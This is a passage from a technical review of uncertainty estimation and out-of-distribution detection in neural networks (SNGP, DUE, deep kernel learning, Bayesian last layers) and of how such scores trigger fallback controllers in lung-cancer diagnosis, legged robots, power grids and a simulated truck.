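for positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. To enforce this, SNGP uses *spectral normalization*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At every training step, the software estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if it exceeds a limit $c$.

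The limit alone gives only the upper bound, since a matrix of zeros also satisfies it. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output to give $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the block multiplies every distance by something between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Over ten blocks with $c = 0.5$, however, the bounds are about 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee prevents different inputs from mapping to the same point but still allows the distance between them to shrink about a thousandfold.

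These networks also cannot keep all inputs apart if they have fewer features than input dimensions, because no continuous mapping can. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues cite work showing that networks can approximately preserve distances despite a large reduction in dimension, but this can hold only for a restricted set of inputs, and an OOD input may lie outside it. Postels and colleagues add that spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance, which may be the wrong distance for images. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues had already argued that the two bounds together usually lead to features that reflect meaning instead of raw pixel differences. This is an empirical hope, because the inequality involves only the chosen distance.

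The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate GP. The software draws a matrix $W$ from a standard normal distribution and a vector $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, keeps both fixed, and computes $D$ random cosine features:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

For large $D$, the product $\Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')$ is close to the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1. The logit for class $k$ is $\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, and training adjusts only the weights $\beta_k$ in the output layer. Because the cosine features do not decay with distance, they avoid the problem of a finite model being most certain far from its data.

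Third, SNGP computes a variance for each logit with a Laplace approximation for the output weights. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and the resulting variance are

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_k^2(x) = \Phi(h(x))^\top\,\Sigma_k\,\Phi(h(x)),$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training input $i$. The factor $p(1-p)$ gives confidently classified examples little weight. If 100 training images have the same features as a new image, the variance is about 0.04 when the model predicts 50/50 for them and 0.50 when it predicts 99/1. So the variance depends on how easy the nearby training images are, as well as on how close they lie.

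Finally, SNGP shrinks the logits before the softmax. A common approximation divides each logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_k^2/8}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance. With a prior variance of 1, the divisor is at most about 1.18. For logits of 4 and 0, this would lower the leading probability only from 0.982 to 0.967. Most of the loss of confidence on distant inputs must therefore come from the logits, which return towards zero like the mean of any GP with this kernel. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended account of the method, describes the result as combining distance to the decision boundary with distance to the training data, and argues that both deserve equal weight.

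For OOD detection, SNGP computes the score $K/(K+\sum_k e^{f_k})$ from its logits $f_k$. This score rises with the energy score, so the two rank inputs in the same order. SNGP differs from an ordinary energy detector in how the network produces the logits.

On two-dimensional toy data, SNGP was the only neural method whose uncertainty resembled that of a full GP. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of requests to a conversational assistant, some outside the assistant's scope. They found it competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection, and better than other single-network methods.

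### Two variants: DUE and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

DUE keeps the constraint on the features but approximates the GP with *inducing points*, a limited number of learned points in feature space that summarise the training data. The approximation keeps the kernel's full prior variance, so the GP's variance returns to that value far from the inducing points. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), which introduced DUE, reports that the method needs no pretraining and no more computation than an ordinary softmax network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD set, DUE detected OOD images better than all other single-network methods in the comparison.

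Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses an ordinary softmax classifier instead of a GP. Mukhoti and colleagues train the classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then run the training data through it once and fit a Gaussian distribution, with its own covariance matrix, to the features of each class. The density of a new input's features under these Gaussians, weighted by class frequency and summed, measures how similar the input is to the training data. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. They advise ignoring the softmax when the density is low.

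| | SNGP | DUE | Deep Deterministic Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on features | Spectral normalization | Spectral normalization | Spectral normalization |
| Model of the features | GP from random cosines | GP with inducing points | One Gaussian per class |
| When it is fitted | With the network | With the network | After training |
| OOD score | Based on the logits | Softmax entropy | Low feature density |

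Keeping the two scores separate is an advantage over SNGP, whose adjusted softmax mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. To check the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of their partly ambiguous digits. Density on test images rose with more data while softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected if density reflects epistemic uncertainty and entropy reflects aleatoric uncertainty. They report that the method outperformed SNGP and matched deep ensembles on several OOD benchmarks, which suggests that well-behaved features matter more than the GP on top of them.

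Unlike a GP's variance, however, a density can falsely flag inputs that are rare but well understood. Each class's covariance matrix also requires more examples of that class than there are features, unless the software adds a correction.

### Overfitting the kernel and the network together

A GP usually has only a few kernel parameters, and fitting them by maximum likelihood rarely causes serious overfitting. In deep kernel learning, every weight in the network is a kernel parameter. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that fitting all of these weights by maximum likelihood can cause worse overfitting than training the same network without a GP.

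The quantity that training maximises is the log marginal likelihood,

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert - \tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \text{constant}.$$

The second term measures the fit to the data, and the first penalises complexity. Early work on deep kernels relied on the penalty to prevent overfitting. Ober and colleagues prove that if the kernel's overall scale is also fitted, the second term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum, whatever the kernel. Any difference between fully trained kernels must then come from the first term, which improves as the training points become more correlated, and a flexible network can correlate nearly all of them.

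They demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with 200 points. The deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while a plain network with the same layers overfitted less. The kernel's correlation between inputs was close to 1 everywhere. This is the worst outcome for an OOD detector, because at a correlation of 0.99, a single noise-free observation reduces the variance at another input to 2% of its prior value, however far away that input is.

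Wilson and colleagues dispute the mechanism. They point out that the fitted scale depends on the kernel and the outputs, so it brings a measure of fit back into the first term. For example, with two noise-free points whose correlation is $r$ and a fitted scale, the log marginal likelihood is, apart from a constant, $\frac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ when both outputs are 1, and minus that amount when the outputs are 1 and −1. Increasing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.99 raises it from 0.55 to 2.65 in the first case and lowers it from −0.55 to −2.65 in the second.

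The reply is therefore right that training does not reward correlation indiscriminately. But training does reward a network for giving the same features to inputs with the same output, and no term in the formula controls where the network maps unfamiliar inputs. The reply also does not refute the experiments. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data and that training needs care, and they suggest options such as pretraining the network and then freezing it. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise treats overfitting on small datasets as an established problem.

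In practice, training on small random batches limits the damage because the noise it adds discourages overfitting. Ober and colleagues showed the effect of batch size with a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the model's bound on the log marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per image and slightly reduced its error on test images. Yet the log-likelihood of the test answers fell from −4.74 to −10.43 because the model's uncertainty estimates became much worse. Sampling the network's weights instead of fitting a single set largely removed the problem and gave a test log-likelihood of 0.42, but it required storing and running many samples.

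### Uncertain last layers for ReLU networks

A less ambitious repair leaves the trained network as it is and treats only its last layer's weights as uncertain. Its target is the tendency of ReLU networks to become completely confident far from the data, because their logits keep growing in a straight line. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution on those weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For two classes and last-layer features $\phi$, the probability of class 1 is approximately the logistic function of

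$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}.$$

As an input moves away from the data by a growing factor $\alpha$, the numerator eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The denominator does too, because the variance inside the square root grows as $\alpha^2$. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and confidence stays below 1. The sign of $z$ never changes, so the predicted class is the same as before.

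Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the last-layer repair raised AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000. With a digit classifier, it reached only 0.096, and average confidence was still 99.9%. The theorem covers two-class classifiers, but both of these have ten classes. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reached 0.973 on the same noise, and deep kernel learning reached 0.997. The last-layer repair changed little on ordinary OOD images. With house numbers as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, AUROC went from 0.958 to 0.964.

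Even where the theorem applies, "below 1" can be very close to 1. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers trace this to the rate at which the variance grows. To push confidence all the way down to an even split, the variance has to grow faster than $\alpha^2$. Their method makes it grow as $\alpha^3$. With a logit of $3\alpha$, the formula above gives these probabilities for the predicted class:

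| $\alpha$ | No variance | Variance $\alpha^2$ | Variance $\alpha^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.617 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.512 |

The quadratic growth occurs because the network has a finite number of ReLU units. Kristiadi and colleagues add the missing variance with a GP that corresponds to infinitely many units, whose bends lie at regular intervals along each input axis. In one dimension its variance is proportional to $|x|^3$, so it is negligible near the origin, where they centre the data, and very large far away. They can therefore add it to a trained network without retraining or changing its average output. Under the same kind of approximation, they prove that confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

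To help with less extreme inputs, they add the same variance at the hidden layers too. The table gives FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs missed, averaged over five OOD sets:

| Familiar data | One network | Deep ensemble | Uncertain last layer | With cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 24.2% |
| House numbers | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 9.6% |
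| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

For the last column, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the size of the added variance on synthetic noise images, which slightly worsened calibration on familiar data. Tuning on familiar images alone gave 3.9%, 29.6%, 13.8% and 65.8%. With that tuning, the extra variance hardly helped on CIFAR-10. Even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the OOD images on CIFAR-100, so a guarantee about infinitely distant inputs is weak evidence of how well a method detects nearby ones.

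### Good detection, poor calibration

Almost all the evidence so far is about separating two collections of inputs. Postels and colleagues examined whether the uncertainty of such single-network methods also tracks the model's performance as conditions gradually change. They tested SNGP, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and several related methods on increasingly corrupted photographs, and then on street scenes, where a network must label every pixel. The street scenes included corrupted real images and simulated driving scenes. The methods scaled to these larger tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under both artificial and realistic shifts.

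A distance score can detect unusual images without indicating how risky they are. On the brightened CIFAR-10 images from Guérin and colleagues, accuracy fell much further at triple brightness than at double. A distance score that had already reached its maximum at double brightness would separate both sets perfectly from the originals, with an AUROC of 1, but it would not show that the classifier was much less accurate on the brighter set. Distance in feature space also doesn't reflect which changes the classifier can tolerate. An engineer needs this information to make a car slow down in proportion to the risk, but may not need it for a warning light.

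Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly training constrained the features. For some methods, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to detection or calibration. This casts doubt on the claim that preserving distances makes these methods work.

### Gaussian processes fitted to a finished classifier

Engineers can also add the GP after training. *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Sung and colleagues, 2024) takes 32 features from inside a trained classifier and fits one GP per class, using only that class's images, to predict the classifier's raw output for the class. The prediction has a high mean and a small variance on a familiar image, and a low mean and a large variance far from the data. The OOD score is the average difference between an image's predictive distribution and those of held-out familiar images. The held-out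 images are also used to set the threshold, so the method needs no OOD data at any stage.

When the familiar data were digits and the threshold was set to accept 95% of them, the detector missed 24% of clothing images and almost none of the colour photographs. When the familiar data were ImageNet pictures, it missed between 49% and 82% of OOD images, depending on the OOD set. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher miss rates to the large variation within each class of real-world objects. They assume that the chosen features separate familiar inputs from OOD ones, but the classifier's training does not enforce this.

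Their AUROCs, between 0.56 and 0.73 on ImageNet, should be read with caution because they change with the threshold, which a true AUROC cannot do. They equal the average of the accuracies on familiar and OOD images at that threshold. The comparison with other methods is also doubtful, because the energy score has an AUROC below 0.1 on every ImageNet test. It ranked the images almost perfectly backwards, so reversing its sign would give an AUROC above 0.9.

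### Abstaining on lung cancer slides

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. TRUECAM uses SNGP, a distance-aware network, to estimate uncertainty. It cuts each slide into small tiles, discards those that don't clearly resemble either type, and averages the predictions for the rest.

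TRUECAM decides when to abstain using *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible answers. The developers run the model on patients with known diagnoses and choose a probability cut-off so that the set should contain the right answer for, say, 95% of similar patients. If both cancer types pass the cut-off, the case goes to a pathologist. With a cut-off of 30%, for instance, a prediction split 80% to 20% gives one answer, while a split of 60% to 40% gives two.

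The main test used an image network called Inception-v3 and 89 patients. The original network misdiagnosed 14 of them. With TRUECAM and a 95% target, the system misdiagnosed fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. Part of this gain came from SNGP and the removal of ambiguous tiles, which raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, leaving roughly 9 errors. Abstaining removed about 5 more errors, so the system would have correctly diagnosed about 10 of the 15 patients it sent to a pathologist.

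Stricter targets require many more abstentions. With a 99% target and no tiles removed, only 1.9% of the definite answers were wrong. Xiaoge Zhang and colleagues report that this version gave a correct definite answer for 7 more patients than a version with Monte Carlo dropout, an increase of 23.4%. That implies it answered correctly for about 37 of the 89 patients and abstained on more than half.

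These abstentions depend on the class probabilities, and the conformal guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones. TRUECAM therefore checks separately for OOD slides. The test set for this check contained 218 slides of non-cancerous tissue from beside a tumour, for which both possible answers are wrong. When half of the inputs were such slides and there was no OOD check, the prediction set contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time. Screening out 98% of the OOD slides restored this to 93.1%, but also rejected 13.1% of the familiar ones.

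The GP's variance was not always the better OOD score. With Inception-v3 it had an AUROC of 0.910, while a score based on the average softmax confidence of the tiles reached 0.960. With two large networks pretrained on pathology images, the order reversed:

| Network | GP variance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| UNI | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| CONCH | 0.993 | 0.854 |

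Feature quality may explain the reversal, since a GP can only measure distances in the network's feature space. SNGP ran almost as fast as the original network and about five times as fast as Monte Carlo dropout. Xiaoge Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested TRUECAM in a clinic where pathologists take over the cases on which it abstains, so its effect on patients is unknown.

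## From an uncertainty score to a decision to fall back

When TRUECAM abstains, a pathologist takes over the case. A robot or a power grid often can't wait for a person, so its designers need something else to take over when the uncertainty score is high. Such a system has five parts:

- a main model, which is in control by default
- a score $S(x)$
- a threshold $\lambda$
- a fallback, which takes over when $S(x) \ge \lambda$
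- a rule for returning control to the main model

Four designs from the second half of 2026 handle these parts differently. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) trains a neural network to run a simulated local power grid, with a conventional optimisation program as the fallback. In *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot stops using its camera and walks using only its joint and motion sensors. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a series of fallbacks that begins with stopping and ends with asking a person. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned controller with a less efficient one that reliably reaches the goal.

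| System | Trigger for the fallback | Fallback | Main model returns when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Disagreement in an ensemble with dropout | Optimisation program | The score is below the threshold |
| Legged robot | A gate trained to recognise corrupted images | Walking without the camera | The gate's score reaches 0.8 |
| Ordered fallbacks | Fixed rules reject every proposed action | Stop, back up, replan, ask a person | A proposed action passes the rules |
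| Policy wrapper | Estimated future reward has not risen enough | Controller that reaches the goal | The estimate rises enough, or at random |

Of the four, only the power-grid controller uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to switch, and none uses a GP. Zhong and colleagues compute a variance from an ensemble or dropout, but they use it to rank proposed actions and to decide when the ranking should override the robot's first choice. Choosing a threshold and a fallback is difficult in much the same ways for all these scores.

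### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of the OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the rest. Its FPR@95 is 10%, far better than the ImageNet results described earlier. A million inputs then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are true, or 1.8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $t$ of the OOD inputs and a share $f$ of the familiar ones, then

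$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a benchmark with equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, 95% of this detector's alarms would be correct. If only one input in 1,000 were OOD, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the fallback takes over. If the detector's errors were independent, this would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.0125% and raise the share of alarms that are true to 85%, while still catching 73% of OOD inputs. But successive pictures look alike, so the cause of one false alarm is usually still in view in the next picture, and the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays the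 response.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A detector can be worth using even if almost all its alarms are false. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed failure, $C_F$ the cost of an unnecessary fallback, and $q$ the probability, given the score, that the main model would fail. Leaving the main model in control has an expected cost of $q\,C_M$. Falling back has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_F$, if the fallback itself never fails. Falling back is therefore the cheaper choice when

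$$q \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the system should fall back whenever the probability of failure is above about 0.1%.

To apply this to the million inputs, assume that the main model fails on every OOD input and on no familiar one. With the cost of an unnecessary fallback as the unit, the total costs are:

| Cost of one missed failure | Never fall back | Use the detector | Always fall back |
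|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 50,950 | 999,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 149,950 | 999,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,049,950 | 999,000 |

Using the detector is worse than not using it if a missed failure costs less than about 56 units. If a missed failure costs more than about 9,500 units, never using the main model would be cheaper, because the detector misses 100 OOD inputs.

Moving the threshold can improve on these totals. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ be the densities of the score among OOD and familiar inputs. Raising $\lambda$ slightly lets a few more OOD inputs pass and spares a few familiar ones. At the cheapest threshold the two effects cancel:

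$$\pi\, C_M\, p_{\text{out}}(\lambda) = (1-\pi)\, C_F\, p_{\text{in}}(\lambda).$$

If the scores follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for OOD ones, the solution is

$$\lambda = 1 + \tfrac12 \log\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}.$$

If one input in 1,000 is OOD and a missed failure carries a loss of 1,000 units, the best threshold is about 1.0. The detector then misses 16% of OOD inputs and flags 16% of familiar ones. If the loss is only 100 units, the best threshold rises to 2.15, and the detector misses 56% of OOD inputs and flags 1.6% of familiar ones. The same detector should therefore have very different thresholds in a delivery robot and in an aircraft.

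Engineers seldom know how common OOD inputs will be or what uncertainty scores they will get, so they usually choose an error rate they can tolerate and find the threshold that achieves it on held-out data.

### Calibrating on held-out data

A threshold set on familiar data alone, as for FPR@95, fixes the false alarm rate but not the share of dangerous inputs that the detector misses. Zhang instead sets the threshold to fix the share of misses.

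The score comes from several critics, which are networks that estimate the future reward from an action. Each critic predicts a distribution of rewards, and dropout gives several versions of each prediction. The software computes the variance of each quantile across all these predictions, then averages the variances to get the score. Training also encourages differences between the critics' average predictions, as a precaution against epistemic collapse.

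To set the threshold, Zhang compares the learned controller with a reference policy on held-out simulations that include surges in demand, drops in solar power and price spikes. Zhang then keeps only the *critical* states, in which the learned controller does much worse than the reference. With 500 critical states and a tolerance of 10% misses, the threshold would be about the 50th-lowest score, so the fallback would take over in the other 90%. Each ensemble needs its own threshold because independently trained ensembles produce scores on different scales.

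| Tolerated misses | Episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost covers unsafe voltages and overloaded equipment, and the excess is the amount above the reference policy's cost. If the fallback removed all of the excess in the episodes where it acted, choosing those episodes at random would remove about 76% and 62% of the total excess. The score therefore helps, but much of the benefit comes from using the fallback most of the time.

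Disagreement was more useful for predicting lost reward than for detecting OOD episodes. With five critics, its AUROC for OOD episodes was 0.979, about the same as the 0.967 to 0.977 of four detectors that measure density or distance in the controller's features. But its rank correlation with the reward lost, which matters more for a fallback than AUROC, was 0.61, while theirs were between −0.16 and −0.22.

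The 10% tolerance applies only to critical states like those in the calibration set. Zhang also lists ageing cables among the possible causes of OOD conditions, but the calibration set has no such cases. If ageing cables produce lower scores than demand surges, the fallback will miss more than 10% of the dangerous states caused by ageing cables.

The legged robot shows how large such an effect can be. Its gate gives a score near 1 for a clean camera image and near 0 for a corrupted one. Wang and colleagues trained it on blocked images, random noise and rectangular patches, then tested it on stripes and on ellipses that resemble reflections. With the threshold at 0.5 in both tests, the results were:

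| Corruption | AUROC | Corrupted steps caught | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types used in training | 0.999 | 96.9% | 0.4% |
| New types | 0.995 | 76.0% | 0.3% |

The share of misses rose from 3% to 24%, while AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank the images, hardly changed. If clean images score 0.9 and a striped one scores 0.6, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold below 0.6 still lets the striped image pass. A different threshold would have caught more of the new corruptions, but engineers would have needed examples of them to find it.

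Zhong and colleagues also use conformal prediction, as TRUECAM does, but they use it to set a threshold on predicted collision risk. They too warn that a new building, different lighting or a change to the robot invalidates the calibration.

### A fallback that works in the unfamiliar situation

A fallback must be safe in the situation that triggered it. If it fails there with probability $r$, switching is worthwhile only when

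$$(q-r)\,C_M \ge (1-q)\,C_F.$$

When $r$ is as large as $q$, no threshold can help. This can easily happen if the fallback depends on the same sensors or assumptions as the main model. For example, Zhang tests whether the score rises when an attacker falsifies the grid's sensor readings. The optimisation program also works from the reported state of the grid, so false readings could lead it to a wrong action.

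Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the fallback no camera data. They first trained a teacher network in simulation with a terrain map, which they hid in about 40% of the runs on ordinary ground so that the teacher also learned to walk without it. A second network then learned to imitate the teacher from camera images. They tested three versions with severely corrupted images on five kinds of terrain, with 100 runs on each. The version whose teacher had always seen the map failed every run. With fallback training but no gate, the robot succeeded in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the terrain. Adding the gate and its variance estimate raised this to between 95% and 100%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the fallback rather than from detecting when to use it.

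All five terrains were slopes, stairs or rough ground. Wang and colleagues did not test the fallback on gaps or high platforms, because a robot without vision cannot prepare for a jump.

The alarm must also come while recovery is still possible. In one example with a clear camera image, the predicted variance stayed low before the legged robot jumped a gap. It rose sharply once the robot was in the air, when the edges of the gap had left the camera's view. An alarm based on that rise would come too late to prevent the jump.

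For a wheeled robot, timing is a matter of stopping distance. At speed $v$, with braking deceleration $a$ and a delay $\Delta$ before the brakes act, the robot travels

$$d = v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second and decelerating at 2 metres per second squared travels 1 metre before it stops. On the robot computer that Zhong and colleagues measured, the learned model took a median of 590 milliseconds to rank the proposed actions, so waiting for the ranking before braking would add 1.18 metres. In the slowest 1% of cases, ranking took at least 870 milliseconds, which would add at least 1.74 metres. Checking the fixed safety rules took 14 milliseconds, which would add about 3 centimetres. The robot therefore checks the rules without waiting for the learned model. One rule rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to complete its tested braking manoeuvre,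 so a safe stop should remain available at every step if the robot's model of its surroundings is correct.

### Returning control

If the score hovers around a single threshold, control can pass back and forth many times a second. This can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold to enter the fallback and a stricter one to leave it. The legged robot stops using its camera when the gate's score falls below 0.5 and starts again only when the score reaches 0.8. Suppose the camera is in use and the next six scores are these:

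| Gate score | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.5 | camera | fallback | camera | fallback | camera | camera |
| Hysteresis | camera | fallback | fallback | fallback | fallback | camera |

Hysteresis cuts the number of switches from four to two, but the robot spends longer without its camera. Wang and colleagues considered blending the camera data in gradually, but the walking controller had been trained with either all of the terrain information or none, so a partial signal would itself have been unfamiliar to it.

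### Several fallbacks in order

With a single fallback, every alarm has the same cost. Zhong and colleagues arrange four in order, so that the robot asks for help only when it cannot solve the problem itself:

1. Stop, using the tested braking manoeuvre.
2. Reverse to the last position where the rules allowed some action.
3. Plan again with more candidate actions and a shorter time horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control.

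They argue that developers should report how often a robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that never moves has no collisions. In their simulated tests, with 600 episodes per version, the rates were:

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With fixed safety rules | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
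| With rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The fixed rules prevented most of the collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. The learned ranking, which includes the ensemble or dropout variance, raised success by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. It also reduced collisions further, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

### What a formal guarantee assumes

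Malaniya and colleagues prove that their combined controller eventually reaches its goal. A critic estimates future reward from the current state, and the combined controller stores one estimate as a reference. When a new estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the learned controller acts and the new estimate becomes the reference. When it doesn't, the learned controller may still act, with a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise the fallback acts.

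The proof requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit $\bar v$. Each time the learned controller acts because of the critic's estimate, the reference value rises by at least $\nu$, so starting from $v_0$ this can happen at most $(\bar v - v_0)/\nu$ times. The learned controller also eventually stops being chosen at random, because the probabilities of those choices have a finite sum. After some point only the fallback acts, and by assumption it reaches the goal from any state. If it does so only with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the combined controller has the same guarantee.

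The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the fallback and would hold even if the critic's estimates were worthless. It applies to one fixed environment, so it no longer holds if an unfamiliar floor or payload keeps the fallback from reaching the goal. It also doesn't rule out collisions or other violations on the way.

Nor does the theorem promise success within a particular time. In a test where the controller had to balance a pendulum, $\nu$ was 0.0155 and the upper limit was 0. With an initial estimate of −100, the learned controller could have about 6,450 turns, but each episode lasted only 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues varied the minimum share of steps that the random rule was designed to give the learned controller, and counted how often the pendulum was in the goal region at the end:

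| Target share of steps | 0% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learned controller | 100% | 100% | 99% | 72% | 12% | 2% |
| Strong learned controller | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Alone, the weak controller never reached the goal, and the strong one reached it in 77% of episodes. At the 10% setting, the combination with the strong controller also had a better average reward (−203) than the fallback alone (−373) or the learned controller alone (−341).

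### What safety engineers ask of a detector

Hodge and colleagues ask developers to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector", because a safety case needs requirements that someone can check. They prioritize missing few OOD inputs over a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. In the million-input example, 98% of the alarms would be false.

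They also want a guaranteed limit on how long a detector can take, which very few papers report. Detectors should also ignore changes that are irrelevant to the task. For instance, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should keep working under a black one. Like Guérin and colleagues, they don't equate unfamiliar with unsafe, but they add that a safety case doesn't cover situations outside the intended conditions, even if the system operates safely there.

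Citing earlier work, Hodge and colleagues consider deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation, and suitable only for testing before deployment and for systems with low safety requirements. The power-grid controller, which relies on both methods to decide when to switch, has so far run only in simulation. The design by Zhong and colleagues is easier to reconcile with this judgement, because the ensemble's variance can only affect the robot's choice among actions that the fixed rules permit.

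## Ensemble triggers tested in driving, games and robots

Most direct evidence on ensembles as triggers comes from simulated driving and video games, where researchers can stage dangerous situations and count failures. Trials on robot policies followed in 2026, and most used estimators other than ensembles.

### A truck on a simulated highway

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used reinforcement learning to train software to drive a truck on a three-lane, one-way highway. The software tried actions and received rewards for speed and penalties for collisions and near misses. Every second it chose one of ten actions, which were hard braking and combinations of lane changes with gentle acceleration or braking. Ten networks each estimated every action's *value*, the total future reward to expect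 after taking it. Each network started with different weights and trained on its own random half of the truck's experience. Each also had a random prior function to keep its estimates distinct where data were missing.

The trigger is the coefficient of variation of the ten value estimates for action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the estimates}}{\text{mean of the estimates}}$$

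In ordinary traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01 for the chosen actions, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The truck takes the action with the highest average value among those whose ratio is below the threshold. If every action's ratio exceeds the threshold, the truck falls back to staying in its lane and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

In training, the other drivers' preferred speeds lay between 15 and 35 metres per second. For one test, the researchers put a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck, which was travelling at 25 metres per second and could not change lanes because of slow traffic beside it. A single network trained on the same task braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble's average values were also highest for keeping speed at first, so acting on the averages alone would have caused a collision. But the ratio exceeded the threshold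 as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range. At that distance the truck could still stop by braking hard, which takes 78 metres, but not by braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, which takes 312 metres.

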